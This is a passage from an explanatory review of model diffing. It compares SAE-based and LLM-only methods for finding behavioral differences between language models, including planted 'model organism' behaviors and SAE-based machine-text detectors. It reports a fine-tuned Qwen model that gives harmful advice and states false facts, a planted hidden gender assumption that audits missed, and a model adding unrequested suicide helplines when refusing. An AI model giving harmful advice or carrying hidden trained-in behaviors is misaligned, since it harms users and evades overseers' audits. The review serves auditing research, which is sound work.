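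Next, the method turns each description into an embedding, which two standard techniques shorten to 30 numbers. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups similar descriptions and can leave out those that don't fit any group. It sets the number of groups automatically, whereas the clustering method that Jiang and colleagues tested always produced ten. Gemini then writes one testable hypothesis for each group.

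Each description in a group counts as a vote for the model it names, and the hypothesis names the model with the most votes. If 80 of the 100 descriptions in a group about tables name model A, the hypothesis is that A uses more tables. Kempf and colleagues drop any group in which the leading model has less than 65% of the votes. This rule works well for large groups but less well for small ones. If the votes were random, the leading model would reach 65% only about 0.4% of the time in a group of 100, but 26% of the time in a group of 20. The vote could also fail when a group contains opposite descriptions, because "A is more concise" and "B is more verbose" describe the same difference but count for different models.

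Kempf and colleagues changed the SAE method less. Besides giving the reader model the prompt, they asked for 40 hypotheses instead of ten, to match the LLM-only method's output more closely. An LLM then put the SAE's hypotheses into the same format as the LLM-only method's, so that phrasing wouldn't affect the scores. Both methods used answers to the same 1,000 WildChat prompts, and another 500 prompts served as the test.

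### Frequency and accuracy

For each test prompt, an LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash again) picks the answer that shows the trait more strongly, or neither, without knowing which model the hypothesis names. Let $J(h, t_i)$ be the verdict on hypothesis $h$ for prompt $i$ and its two answers. It is 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if the judge picks the other model, and 0 if the judge picks neither. With $n$ prompts, the frequency and accuracy of the hypothesis are

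$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n} \qquad \text{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}$$

This frequency is the share of prompts on which at least one model shows the trait, so it differs from the feature frequency used to select features. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

The verified difference combines these two measures in one number. The judge picks the right model on a share $f \cdot \text{acc}$ of the prompts and the wrong one on a share $f \cdot (1 - \text{acc})$, so the gap is

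$$f \cdot \text{acc} - f \cdot (1 - \text{acc}) = f \cdot (2\,\text{acc} - 1)$$

Kempf and colleagues object that very different hypotheses can get the same score. A trait that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time. A tester looking for rare but dangerous behavior would much rather know about the first trait.

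The statistical evidence for the two hypotheses also differs in strength. On 500 prompts, the rare trait would identify the right model 50 times out of 50, which luck can't plausibly explain. The common trait would do so 275 times out of 500, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. Testing 40 false hypotheses should therefore produce about one such split.

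These gaps are not directly comparable with those in the ten-model comparison, where the judge read one answer at a time. If both models use headings in every answer but one model always uses more, a judge reading single answers will say yes to both and find no gap, while a judge that has to pick the stronger example will find a gap of 100 points.

Kempf and colleagues also report an acceptance rate, the share of hypotheses that the judge confirms on the same 1,000 prompts used to generate them. This rate was usually higher for the LLM-only method. The quota of 40 probably lowered the SAE method's rate, because the LLM writing its hypotheses had to use weaker features than it would for a list of ten.

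### Ratings of interest and abstraction

Because a real difference can still be uninteresting, Kempf and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 rate each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interest and for abstraction, and averaged the three ratings. They told the raters to assume that the hypothesis was true, since frequency and accuracy already test that.

Under the instructions, an interesting hypothesis is surprising and specific, suggests a next step, and affects something important, such as safety or reliability. The abstraction level depends on how much text someone must read to check the claim. A claim about one word or symbol scores 1, a claim about paragraphs scores 3, and a claim about a model's general conduct scores 5. Neither extreme is ideal, because "uses '|' more often" is too narrow and "produces better responses" gives a developer nothing to act on.

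The methods differed most clearly in abstraction. Across the three comparisons, average abstraction ratings were between 3.8 and 4.3 for the LLM-only method and between 2.4 and 3.5 for the SAE method. Both methods' hypotheses were mostly unexciting, with average interest ratings between 1.8 and 2.7.

### Risky financial advice

The fine-tuned Qwen model is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly more generally. Both methods found that it gives harmful advice. The table lists some of the traits they found more often in the fine-tuned model than in the original, with the gap calculated from frequency and accuracy.

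| Method | Trait of the fine-tuned model | Frequency | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Interest | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-only | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 3.4 | 2.67 | 5.0 |
| LLM-only | Gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | 73.0 | 1.67 | 4.0 |
| LLM-only | States false or invented facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | 16.7 | 3.33 | 5.0 |
| SAE | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often oversimplified or overconfident | 17.2% | 96.5% | 16.0 | 4.33 | 5.0 |
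| SAE | Uses more connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful acts | 9.0% | 91.1% | 7.4 | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| SAE | Uses more pronouns that refer back, and promotes aggressive growth strategies | 3.4% | 82.4% | 2.2 | 3.67 | 4.0 |

The plainest description of the harm applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts, probably because people in ordinary conversations rarely ask for advice that could go dangerously wrong. A feature that fired on exactly these answers would barely have cleared the 3-point cut-off that Jiang and colleagues used. The SAE method's description applied to five times as many prompts, but it also covers answers that are merely too simple or too confident, so the SAE didn't necessarily find five times as much harm.

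The interest ratings look unreliable here. A warning that the model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice scored 2.67, while the hypothesis about connecting words ("as", "or" and "to") in harmful sentences scored 4.33. The harm is the important part of both, and the detail about connecting words is probably an accident of which tokens made a feature fire. The raters may have rewarded that detail for being specific and surprising. So the SAE method's higher average on this model (2.71 against 2.24) is weak evidence that its findings were more useful.

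The largest gap in the table by far is for length. Only the LLM-only method found that answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68, though a word count would also have shown this.

The LLM-only method was also alone in reporting that the fine-tuned model makes things up. The claim may well be true, but it was poorly checked. The judge was instructed not to use outside knowledge, so it could reliably catch a false statement only when that statement contradicted the prompt or another part of the answer. Anyone relying on this finding would need to check a sample of the model's factual claims.

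### A model that assumes its user is a woman

Neither method found the planted behavior in Gemma. Instead, both detected side effects of the fine-tuning, including shorter answers and occasional breakdowns into repetition. The LLM-only method's hypothesis about shorter answers had a frequency of 83.0% and an accuracy of 97.3%.

The SAE method detected shorter answers this time, through features that respond to the end of a message. Such a feature should fire once in every finished answer, so it can distinguish two models only if one finishes its answers less often. The 1,024-token limit may have helped by cutting off the original model's longest answers.

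Kempf and colleagues then checked why the assumption about gender had not come up. The fine-tuned model made the assumption when they asked "What should I wear to a wedding?", so the training had worked. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out such an assumption, and only 57 scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

For these 57 prompts, they collected 200 answers from each model and had two LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, look for answers that assumed a female user. The rate was below 7% for both models. It was slightly higher for the original model, but the difference was not statistically significant. A larger test used the 513 of 19,855 WildChat prompts that had the top score for bringing out the behavior, and the two models again assumed a female user about equally often.

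At a rate of 7%, the 57 suitable prompts would produce about four answers that assume a female user in a comparison of 1,000 prompts, and the original model would produce about as many. No method that reads only the answers in that comparison could be expected to find the planted behavior. If the model had assumed a female user on all 57 prompts and the original had never done so, the gap would have been 5.7 points, and either method might have detected it.

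The follow-up also exposed faults in the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest dress, "especially for women", but it labelled one as assuming a female user and the other as describing local culture. It was also inconsistent about advice such as not walking alone in the dark. On the English prompts, the two judges disagreed about which model assumed a female user more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the judge for all the other results too. It should do better with easily visible traits such as tables or answer length, but its verdicts on subtle traits need a human check.

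Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a later attempt on the same Gemma model. It used LLM agents that write their own prompts, send them to both models, and adjust their questions based on the answers. In 50 runs, the agents never reported the assumption about gender. They did find that the fine-tuned model writes short, plain answers, often leaves out its working, and gives support in dangerous situations without mentioning that it is an AI.

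The DeepMind team blames the planted-behavior model rather than the agents, because fine-tuning had changed it in many other ways. That is only partly convincing, since an agent could have asked what to wear to a wedding, which might have revealed the assumption. But the agents reported at most about one difference per run, so they could easily have reported a large side effect instead of a subtle assumption.

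### Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The Gemini comparison is closest to how a company would use model diffing. Both methods found that the preview release uses more formatting, while the stable release is more conversational.

| Method | Release | Trait | Frequency | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-only | Preview | Uses tables to organize information | 11.4% | 96.5% | 10.6 | 3.0 |
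| LLM-only | Preview | Uses clear formatting, headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% | 35.0 | 3.0 |
| LLM-only | Stable | Prefers continuous narrative to separate sections | 15.6% | 84.6% | 10.8 | 4.33 |
| SAE | Preview | Uses pipe and hyphen characters to lay out tables | 9.2% | 95.7% | 8.4 | 1.33 |
| SAE | Preview | Uses more section headers and lists | 72.4% | 78.7% | 41.6 | 2.67 |
| SAE | Preview | Uses more mathematical symbols, units and technical formatting | 18.8% | 78.7% | 10.8 | 2.67 |

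Kempf and colleagues confirmed the main formatting changes without an LLM, by searching the answers for the characters that make up tables and equations. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% in the stable release to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with LaTeX equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The 13.2-point rise in tables is close to the judge's gaps of 10.6 and 8.4. The SAE method identified the increase in mathematical notation explicitly, while the LLM-only method just implied it by describing the stable release as lacking advanced formatting.

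The two methods sometimes differ little. Their hypotheses about tables describe the same tables and have similar frequencies and accuracies. The SAE method's hypothesis scores much lower for abstraction because it mentions the pipes and hyphens used to draw the table, while the LLM-only hypothesis mentions the table itself. An LLM could rewrite the SAE hypothesis in a few seconds. The hypothesis about connecting words in Qwen's harmful advice would be harder to fix, because someone would first have to work out whether those words had anything to do with the difference.

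The wording of a hypothesis also has a large effect on how often it applies. Formatting an answer in sections and writing it as continuous narrative are roughly opposite ends of one scale, yet the hypothesis about sections applied to 87.4% of prompts and the one about narrative to 15.6%. A judge can nearly always tell which of two answers has clearer sections, but "narrative" suggests a story or flowing prose, which fewer answers contain.

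Average accuracy on Gemini was 72.3% for the SAE method and 63.4% for the LLM-only method. Both methods averaged above 87% on each planted-behavior model. The lower Gemini scores make sense, since two releases of one product should differ less than a model and a damaged copy of it. The LLM-only method may have lost more accuracy because it has an LLM list differences for every prompt, even when the answers differ only by chance. The 65% rule may not remove a small group of these random differences. Kempf and colleagues call the two methods closely matched on accuracy in their main text, but say in their appendix that the SAE method did better.

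### Comparing the models token by token

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that looks for the places in an answer where two models' next-token probabilities differ most. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and some services report the highest ones. The method uses neither an SAE nor an LLM's initial reading of the answers.

They took answers written by one model, passed them through both, and scored each position by

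$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{KL}}{H_1 + H_2}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\text{KL} = \sum_t p(t) \ln \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, measures how far one model's token probabilities $p$ are from the other's, $q$. The entropy, $H = -\sum_t p(t) \ln p(t)$, measures how spread out a model's probabilities are. Dividing the divergence by the two entropies gives higher scores to positions where each model puts most of its probability on one token and those tokens differ. The calculation used only the 20 most likely tokens.

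At the highest-scoring positions, each model wrote 20 short continuations, and an LLM looked for differences between the two sets. Almost all the differences it found were in formatting or minor wording. In one answer about a system of equations, the preview release of Gemini always put double dollar signs around a formula and the stable release always used single ones. In a list of anniversary messages, the preview always used headings and the stable release always used bold type. When a user asked about a mouse that kept disconnecting, the stable release used nearly the same heading, "How to Fix It (The Solutions)", in 18 of 20 continuations, while the preview varied its headings.

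Kempf and colleagues suggest that methods based on single tokens may be unable to find more abstract differences. The score probably contributed too. Suppose one model gives double dollar signs a 99% probability and single ones 1%, and the other model does the reverse. The divergence is about 4.5 and the two entropies add up to 0.11, so the score is about 40. Now suppose both models are choosing among 20 names for a character in a story. One gives ten of the names 9% each and the other ten 1% each, and the other model does the reverse. Their preferences are very different, but the score is only about 0.33, because each model spreads its probability over many names. Formatting is one of the few things for which a model gives nearly all the probability to one option, so this score will tend to pick out formatting differences.

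Another limit was that the continuations were too short to show differences in how models build an argument, though a difference in tone might show up within a sentence or two.

### Why the SAE method's lead disappeared

Kempf and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform about equally well overall, while Jiang and colleagues found a clear advantage for the SAE method. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Kempf and colleagues compared only two models at a time. Jiang and colleagues found that the SAE method had a higher verification rate and better coverage only when they compared one model with nine others, and they say LLMs are still useful for simple two-model comparisons.

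The LLM-only method had also improved. The new version compares two answers instead of ten, allows for differences in both directions, and writes hypotheses that a judge can test. So it isn't clear how much of the earlier gap came from using many models and how much from the original version's poor instructions.

Nobody has reported running the improved version on ten models. It could compare them in pairs, but ten models make 45 pairs, so with 1,000 prompts an LLM would have to read 90,000 answers to list the differences. The SAE method would tag each of the 10,000 answers once. With pairwise comparisons, someone would also have to match up the hypotheses from different pairs to tell what was unique to one model. SAE features don't need matching, because each one stays the same whichever model wrote the answer.

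The LLM-only method is easier to start with when comparing two models, because it needs no reader model and describes its findings in plainer terms. Kempf and colleagues recommend the SAE method for details such as symbols and formatting, and suggest combining the two methods. Their measures score only the hypotheses that a method proposes, so they can't show how much either method misses. The test reveals only one large omission, the length of Qwen's answers, and only because the other method happened to find it.

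### How well planted behaviors represent natural ones

Two of the three comparisons use models with planted behaviors, each made with a single training recipe. Researchers call these models "model organisms" because they stand in for models that pick up bad behaviors by accident. These comparisons are fair only if the two kinds of model are similar.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They planted three harmless behaviors in small models: believing false facts about baking cakes, favoring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. They trained each behavior in seven ways. Six used sample conversations, documents about the behavior, or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh altered part of a model's original training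 data, which is closer to how a habit might arise by accident.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that every recipe produced a given behavior about equally often when a prompt called for it. They then tried to discover the behaviors from the models' activations. How hard this was varied widely between recipes, and it was often hardest for models whose original training data had been altered. This suggests that the strength of a behavior is not the only thing that affects how easy it is to discover.

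They also trained 96 models to imitate the answers of models that already had a planted behavior. Investigators using an LLM that describes activations in words found the right behavior 16.3% of the time for these imitators, compared with 41.1% for the directly trained models, possibly because the imitators learned from answers in an ordinary style and did not pick up the unnatural style of the original training data.

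These tests use activations, so they don't directly measure methods that use answers. However, an unnatural style could distort a comparison of answers too. The short answers of the fine-tuned Qwen and Gemma models may come from the format of their training examples and have little to do with harmful advice or gender. Such side effects make it too easy to notice that something has changed, but they may also make the planted behaviour unusually hard to find among the other changes.

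A planted behavior can also be almost invisible in ordinary use. Szablewski and colleagues' directly trained models showed theirs in an average of 0.14% of answers to unrelated prompts. An LLM that read samples of these answers almost never identified the behavior, except in a few submarine models, which the researchers excluded. An SAE applied to the models' own activations also did poorly on general prompts, where only one of 12 models scored above the noise threshold, at 0.062 against 0.057. On prompts about military subjects, all five of the submarine models tested scored above the noise. As with Gemma, the choice of prompts mattered more than which recipe had produced the behavior.

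Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to Gemma's activations might have revealed the assumption about gender. This has some support from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves such strong traces that researchers can often identify the subject from activations on the first few tokens of random text. But these traces may also come from the recipe, and a habit that emerged during broad training might not leave them.

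*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) later tested activation-comparison methods against each other on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. Its new crosscoder found features linked to the planted behavior in all ten, while three earlier versions did so in six, five and four. To count as a success, a feature had to fire on relevant text and produce the behavior when the researchers strengthened it, which is stronger evidence than a matching label. But the same caution applies, because narrow fine-tuning may make the task too easy.

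### Later tests of LLM-only methods

LLM-only methods have since gained better protection against chance findings. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) group prompts by subject and have an LLM write one hypothesis for each group, usually from 20 pairs of answers. Another LLM, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, then scores how well new answers from the group fit the hypothesis.

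A statistical test turns the scores into a p-value for each hypothesis. To allow for testing many hypotheses at once, Pope and colleagues sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \leq 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

and keep the first $k$. This rule, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is designed to keep the expected share of false findings on the list to 5% or less.

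Pope and colleagues tested the method on the September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, instructing it to adopt 36 different personas. In four runs for each persona, the method always found the persona at least once, even though they counted only hypotheses from prompts about other personas. On average, 65% of the groups of prompts about other personas revealed it. But they had chosen these 36 because they show up clearly in ordinary writing, so the test didn't include behaviors as well hidden as Gemma's assumption about gender.

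False findings can be very common without such a check. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied LLM-based methods that look for patterns in a single model's behavior, and found that between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. Using half of the prompts to find patterns and the other half for a strict statistical test reduced the false share to around the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36%. These figures don't carry over directly to comparisons of two models, but they show why a tester should set aside new prompts for checking.

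Google DeepMind tested its agents more simply, by having them compare a model with itself. Any difference they reported had to be false, and they rarely reported one. Kempf and colleagues could use the same control for both of their methods by collecting two sets of answers from one model.

The agents' main advantage is that they aren't limited to a fixed list of prompts. When they compared Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they found that the newer model kept using the name "Elias Thorne" for the heroes of short stories about a brave member of some profession. When they compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, the older model often added suicide helplines when it refused to help with weapons or violence, even if the user hadn't mentioned self-harm. A thousand ordinary conversations might contain few requests of either kind.

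The agents were better at finding a behavior than at working out what triggers it. In one test, the DeepMind team changed the indentation of any Python code in one model's answers whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. An agent noticed that the two models indented code differently, but never connected the difference to animals.

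## Which model wrote a text, and which words each model predicts better

Language models have recognizable styles. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model to identify which model wrote an answer. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing.

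Closely related models were harder to tell apart. The classifier was 59.8% accurate among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing. Sun and colleagues also compared answers from a single model, changing only the rule for picking each next token. Accuracy between any two rules stayed below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the classifier doesn't find large differences in every comparison.

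Models also differ consistently when they rate words rather than write prose. *Machine individuality* (2026) compared ten models' ratings of words on 14 scales. Each model had its own pattern, even after allowing for what all the models agreed on and for each model's general tendency to rate high or low. The best predictor of a model's unusual ratings on one scale was its unusual ratings on the others.

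### What survives rewriting

To find out where the style lies, Sun and colleagues removed or rewrote parts of the answers and trained a new classifier on each version.

| Version of the answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
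| Paraphrased by another LLM | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Summarized in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Because each version had its own classifier, the table shows how much information about the author remains. A classifier trained only on original answers might do much worse on paraphrases.

Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases and translations that meaning identifies a model better than its exact choice of words. The shuffled answers leave other explanations possible, since shuffling destroys most of the meaning and accuracy was still 88.9%. Vocabulary and content probably provide overlapping clues, and either is enough for most answers. A paraphrase can also keep the order of the points and the amount of detail. The summaries are better evidence that the models differ in content, because a single paragraph leaves little room for layout.

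Answer length, which can distort feature counts, explains little of this. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models for one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%.

### Recognizing a style and describing it

A much simpler classifier, using only single words and word pairs, identified the right model 85.5% of the time. Its weights show that GPT-4o more often uses "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude more often uses "according to" and "based on".

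Sun and colleagues showed an LLM 35 pairs of answers from GPT-4o and Claude, without naming the models, and had it condense its notes into five points about each model. It described GPT-4o's answers as detailed and heavily formatted, and Claude's as concise and plain. Three other LLMs gave similar descriptions.

These descriptions are too general to identify a model. In a separate comparison with Grok, the LLM described Gemini as concise, direct and lightly formatted, which is almost how it described Claude. The classifier could tell Claude from Gemini 99.6% of the time, but someone who had only the two descriptions would struggle to tell them apart. VibeCheck tests whether its traits identify the author, while Sun and colleagues report no such test of their descriptions.

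A classifier can succeed without any clue that is worth describing. Suppose an answer contains $n$ independent clues, each of which points to the right one of two models 55% of the time. A majority vote is then right with probability

$$\sum_{k > n/2} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.55^k \, 0.45^{\,n-k}$$

With 401 clues, this comes to about 98%. Real clues overlap, so it would take more of them to reach 98%. A list of ten hypotheses can miss most of what makes a model recognizable, even if every hypothesis is correct.

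A model may also have picked up its recognizable style from another model. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two different base models on the same conversations written by ChatGPT, and the accuracy of telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above chance. When they trained a classifier without Grok's answers, it attributed 82.8% of those answers to ChatGPT. Two models may therefore share a habit because one learned from the other's text, or because both learned from a third model's.

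### Features that mark machine-written text

SAE features could help us describe a style as well as recognize it, because a classifier can weigh hundreds of them and each can have a label. Kuznetsov and colleagues, in *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on the related task of telling human writing from machine writing. Their reader model was Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE of about 16,000 features.

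The texts came from a 2025 competition and included output from dozens of models, from early ones such as OPT to GPT-4o and Llama 3. Kuznetsov and colleagues added up each feature's activations over a text and gave the totals to a classifier built from many small decision trees. The classifier relied mostly on 1–2% of the features.

The competition scored entries by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human and machine texts. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (2025), the organizers' baseline scored 73.42 and the best entry 83.07. The SAE features from layer 16 beat the best entry. Layer 16 also did best of the layers on unfamiliar texts, and competitors had to choose their systems without knowing how they would do on such texts, so the comparison may slightly favor the SAE. Detection with SAEs for two other reader models was about as good on familiar kinds of text but noticeably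 worse on unfamiliar ones.

The SAE features also beat the reader model's ordinary activations, but the comparison was uneven. Kuznetsov and colleagues summed the features but averaged the activations, and only a sum grows with the length of the text. Some of the older models wrote much shorter texts than the rest, so information about length could have helped the SAE features.

Individual features were also informative. Features 3608 and 4645 marked machine text from many models and on many subjects, but did worse than chance on older models such as Flan and T0. Features 8264 and 8689 were specific to GPT-3.5 and its successors, and 14919 was specific to Bloom. For most subjects, knowing whether a feature fired at all was enough, which supports using simple on-or-off tags.

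Kuznetsov and colleagues checked what the features mean in several ways. They read the texts with the highest totals, asked GPT-4o for an interpretation, and used steering, which changes a feature's strength while the model writes. Steering replaces each activation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \lambda A_{\max} d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's column in the decoder, $A_{\max}$ is its highest activation in a set of texts, and $\lambda$ runs from −4 to 4. GPT-4o then described how the writing changed.

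| Feature | What the highest-scoring texts contain | What steering increases |
|---|---|---|
| 3608 | Misplaced numbers, brackets and scientific-looking words | Sentence complexity |
| 4645 | Long, lively stories built from stock phrases | Assertive claims |
| 8689 | Wordy, obvious instructions | Use of synonyms |
| 8264 | Wordy, obvious instructions | Repetition of ideas |
| 1416 | Documents that have lost their formulas | Philosophical digressions |

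The two columns often don't match. For feature 3608, one of the highest-scoring texts is a list of tips for school leavers that stops giving tips and just counts up to 90. Neuronpedia, a public catalog of SAE features, links the feature to mathematical expressions. Kuznetsov and colleagues consider that label too narrow and prefer "excessive complexity", but numbers and brackets fit the catalog's label quite well.

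The disagreement arises partly because steering shows what a feature does to a model's writing when every token is affected, whereas in ordinary text the feature fires on only a few tokens. Looking at what makes the feature fire is a more useful way to learn what a tag indicates about an answer.

Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) tested the labels more directly in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They asked an LLM to rewrite a text to remove only the property described by a feature's label, then measured how much the detector's output changed. Removing the properties of the detector's most important features tended to change its output the most, with rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.81 on academic peer reviews and 0.36 to 0.62 on the competition's texts.

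On the competition's test texts, a detector built on ready-made SAEs had an F1 score of 88.9 when it used all its features and 80.9 when it used only those with reliable labels. After the SAEs were trained further on the competition's texts, the score was 92.2 with either set of features. A conventional detector, made by fine-tuning the reader model itself, scored 75.2.

### Full stops, spaces and other traces of the dataset

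A feature can separate two sets of texts without revealing anything about the writers. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that separated human from ChatGPT-3.5 texts in one dataset with an AUC of 0.82, but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation.

Kantamneni and colleagues had read each feature only at the last token of a text. When they looked at those tokens, they found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space. If a feature only registers whether a text ends in a full stop, and a share $a$ of the machine texts and $h$ of the human texts do, then

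$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1 + a - h}{2}$$

So an AUC of 0.82 would need a gap of 64 percentage points. People don't usually end an essay with a space on purpose, so the spaces more likely came from whatever program collected or saved the human texts.

This discovery did not require the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary classifier, trained on the reader model's activations, over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Max-pooling would probably have hidden this fault, because nearly every text contains a full stop. It would not hide a mark that appears in only one of the two sets.

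The competition's texts have similar faults. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that the human texts often had spaces before commas, or commas after line breaks, probably as a result of processing. Bloom's feature, 14919, responds to such commas and to overlong ellipses, and the GPT feature 8689 also responds to the ellipses. Most of the features important for detection were not among those most sensitive to such faults. Even so, when Dugan and colleagues used ready-made SAEs on the same collection, the most influential features concerned HTML code and software licenses, which are related more to where the texts came from than to who or what wrote them.

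Peer reviews are a more extreme example. Every detector that Dugan and colleagues trained on them was almost perfect, including one that counted only things like punctuation and parts of speech. One feature, for colons after bold headings, fired in 11 human reviews and more than 54,000 by GPT-4o. Another, for an opening square bracket of the kind found in computer code, fired in 7 human reviews and more than 22,000 by Llama. GPT-4o may well use such headings by default, or it may have been prompted to. The brackets seem more likely to come from a program that saved the reviews as a list.

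Anyone who finds such a feature should look at the exact tokens it fires on, then remove the suspected quirk from both sets and repeat the comparison. For the ChatGPT texts, this would mean deleting spaces at the end and giving every text the same final punctuation. If the difference disappears, it depended on the quirk. Finding out whether the quirk comes from the writer would require new texts by the same writers, all collected and saved in the same way. The corrupted characters in GPT-OSS-120B's answers need the same check.

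But discarding all formatting would be a mistake. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting quirk is legitimate evidence if it appears consistently in a model's writing across different contexts. If one chatbot uses tables or headings more than another, that is a real difference that users will notice.

### BehaviorBox: comparing predictions

Two models can also differ in how well they predict text that neither of them wrote. The usual measure is perplexity:

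$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} \ln p_w\right)$$

Here $p_w$ is the probability the model gave to each of the $N$ words that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Because perplexity is one average over a whole collection, it can't show where a model does well or badly.

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, use an SAE to find those places. They took about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other text, and described each word by a list of 770 numbers:

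$$x_w = (e_w,\; p_{w,1},\; p_{w,2})$$

The first 768 numbers, $e_w$, are an embedding of the word in its context from Longformer, a separate language model. The last two are the probabilities that the two compared models gave to the word. Tjuatja and Neubig trained an SAE with 3,000 features to reconstruct these lists. Its features can therefore group words that appear in similar contexts and that one model predicts better than the other.

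Two probabilities among 768 other numbers would have little influence, so the researchers scaled them up to 70% of the list's total magnitude. In trials on a smaller collection, scaling them to 90% left 60% of the features permanently inactive, and many of the rest grouped words with little in common except a large gap between the two probabilities.

For each feature, Tjuatja and Neubig collected up to 50 of the words on which it fired most strongly. They kept the feature if the median gap between the models' probabilities for those words was above 0.1, or if one model's probability was typically more than $e \approx 2.7$ times the other's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet labeled each group of words and checked the labels in a second pass, and Tjuatja and Neubig then corrected or removed bad labels by hand.

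The comparison covered versions of Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. The chat version of the smallest Llama 2 had a perplexity of 13.9 on this text, much worse than the 9.9 of the version without chat training. But of the 26 groups that the method found, the chat version predicted 17 better, including exclamation marks after emotional statements and "were" in phrases such as "if you were". The version without chat training was better at predicting library credits and the double commas in parish registers.

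The smallest Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had almost equal perplexities, 9.86 and 9.80, but they differed in more groups than any pair of models from the same family. Llama was better at predicting tabs and opening quotation marks, while OLMo was better at other white space and some punctuation. Within each family, the larger model predicted unusual spellings and dialect better.

The number of groups is an unreliable count of the differences between two models. When Tjuatja and Neubig compared two sizes of OLMo, four of the five groups that favored the smaller model concerned the same kind of notice about illustrations in HTML files and had identical gaps in probability. Retraining the SAE from a different random start also changed the groups. Some groups may also combine words that one model just happened to predict well, because Tjuatja and Neubig picked the words from the same text they had used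 to train the SAE, and that training included both models' probabilities.

### Whether better prediction shows up in writing

Tjuatja and Neubig tested some of their findings on text that the models wrote themselves. They had the larger Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models write without a prompt, and kept 500 texts of 400 to 600 words from each. They chose eight strings, four that Llama predicted better and four that OLMo did, and checked whether the model that predicted each string better also wrote it more often.

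It did for six of the eight, with p-values from 0.0000085 to 0.03. All six would also pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests. Llama wrote more tabs, quotation marks and web addresses, while OLMo wrote more commas, more white space and more full stops followed by quotation marks. The result for an HTML symbol was not significant, and "morrow", from the old spelling "to-morrow", never appeared in the sample. In a larger set of 5,000 texts, "morrow" appeared 20 times in Llama's and never in OLMo's.

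This is good evidence for punctuation and other short strings, but the test didn't cover the findings about conversation or grammar. A model that predicts a word better doesn't necessarily use it more often. For example, a model that has learned Victorian spelling will predict "to-morrow" well in a Victorian novel, but it probably won't use the word when a user asks for a recipe.

Unlike the comparisons of chatbot answers, BehaviorBox has both models process the same existing text, so differences in the length of their answers can't distort the result. But it can't directly show whether a model flatters its users, refuses a request or adds a disclaimer, because it doesn't examine the model's responses.

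BehaviorBox also requires the probability that each model gives to every word of a text chosen by the researcher, whereas tagging requires only finished answers. Anyone can compute these probabilities for a model they can download, but a chat service that returns only its own answers doesn't provide them. A service that reports only the most likely next tokens isn't enough either, because the next word in the text may not be among them.

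## Political and other value-laden differences

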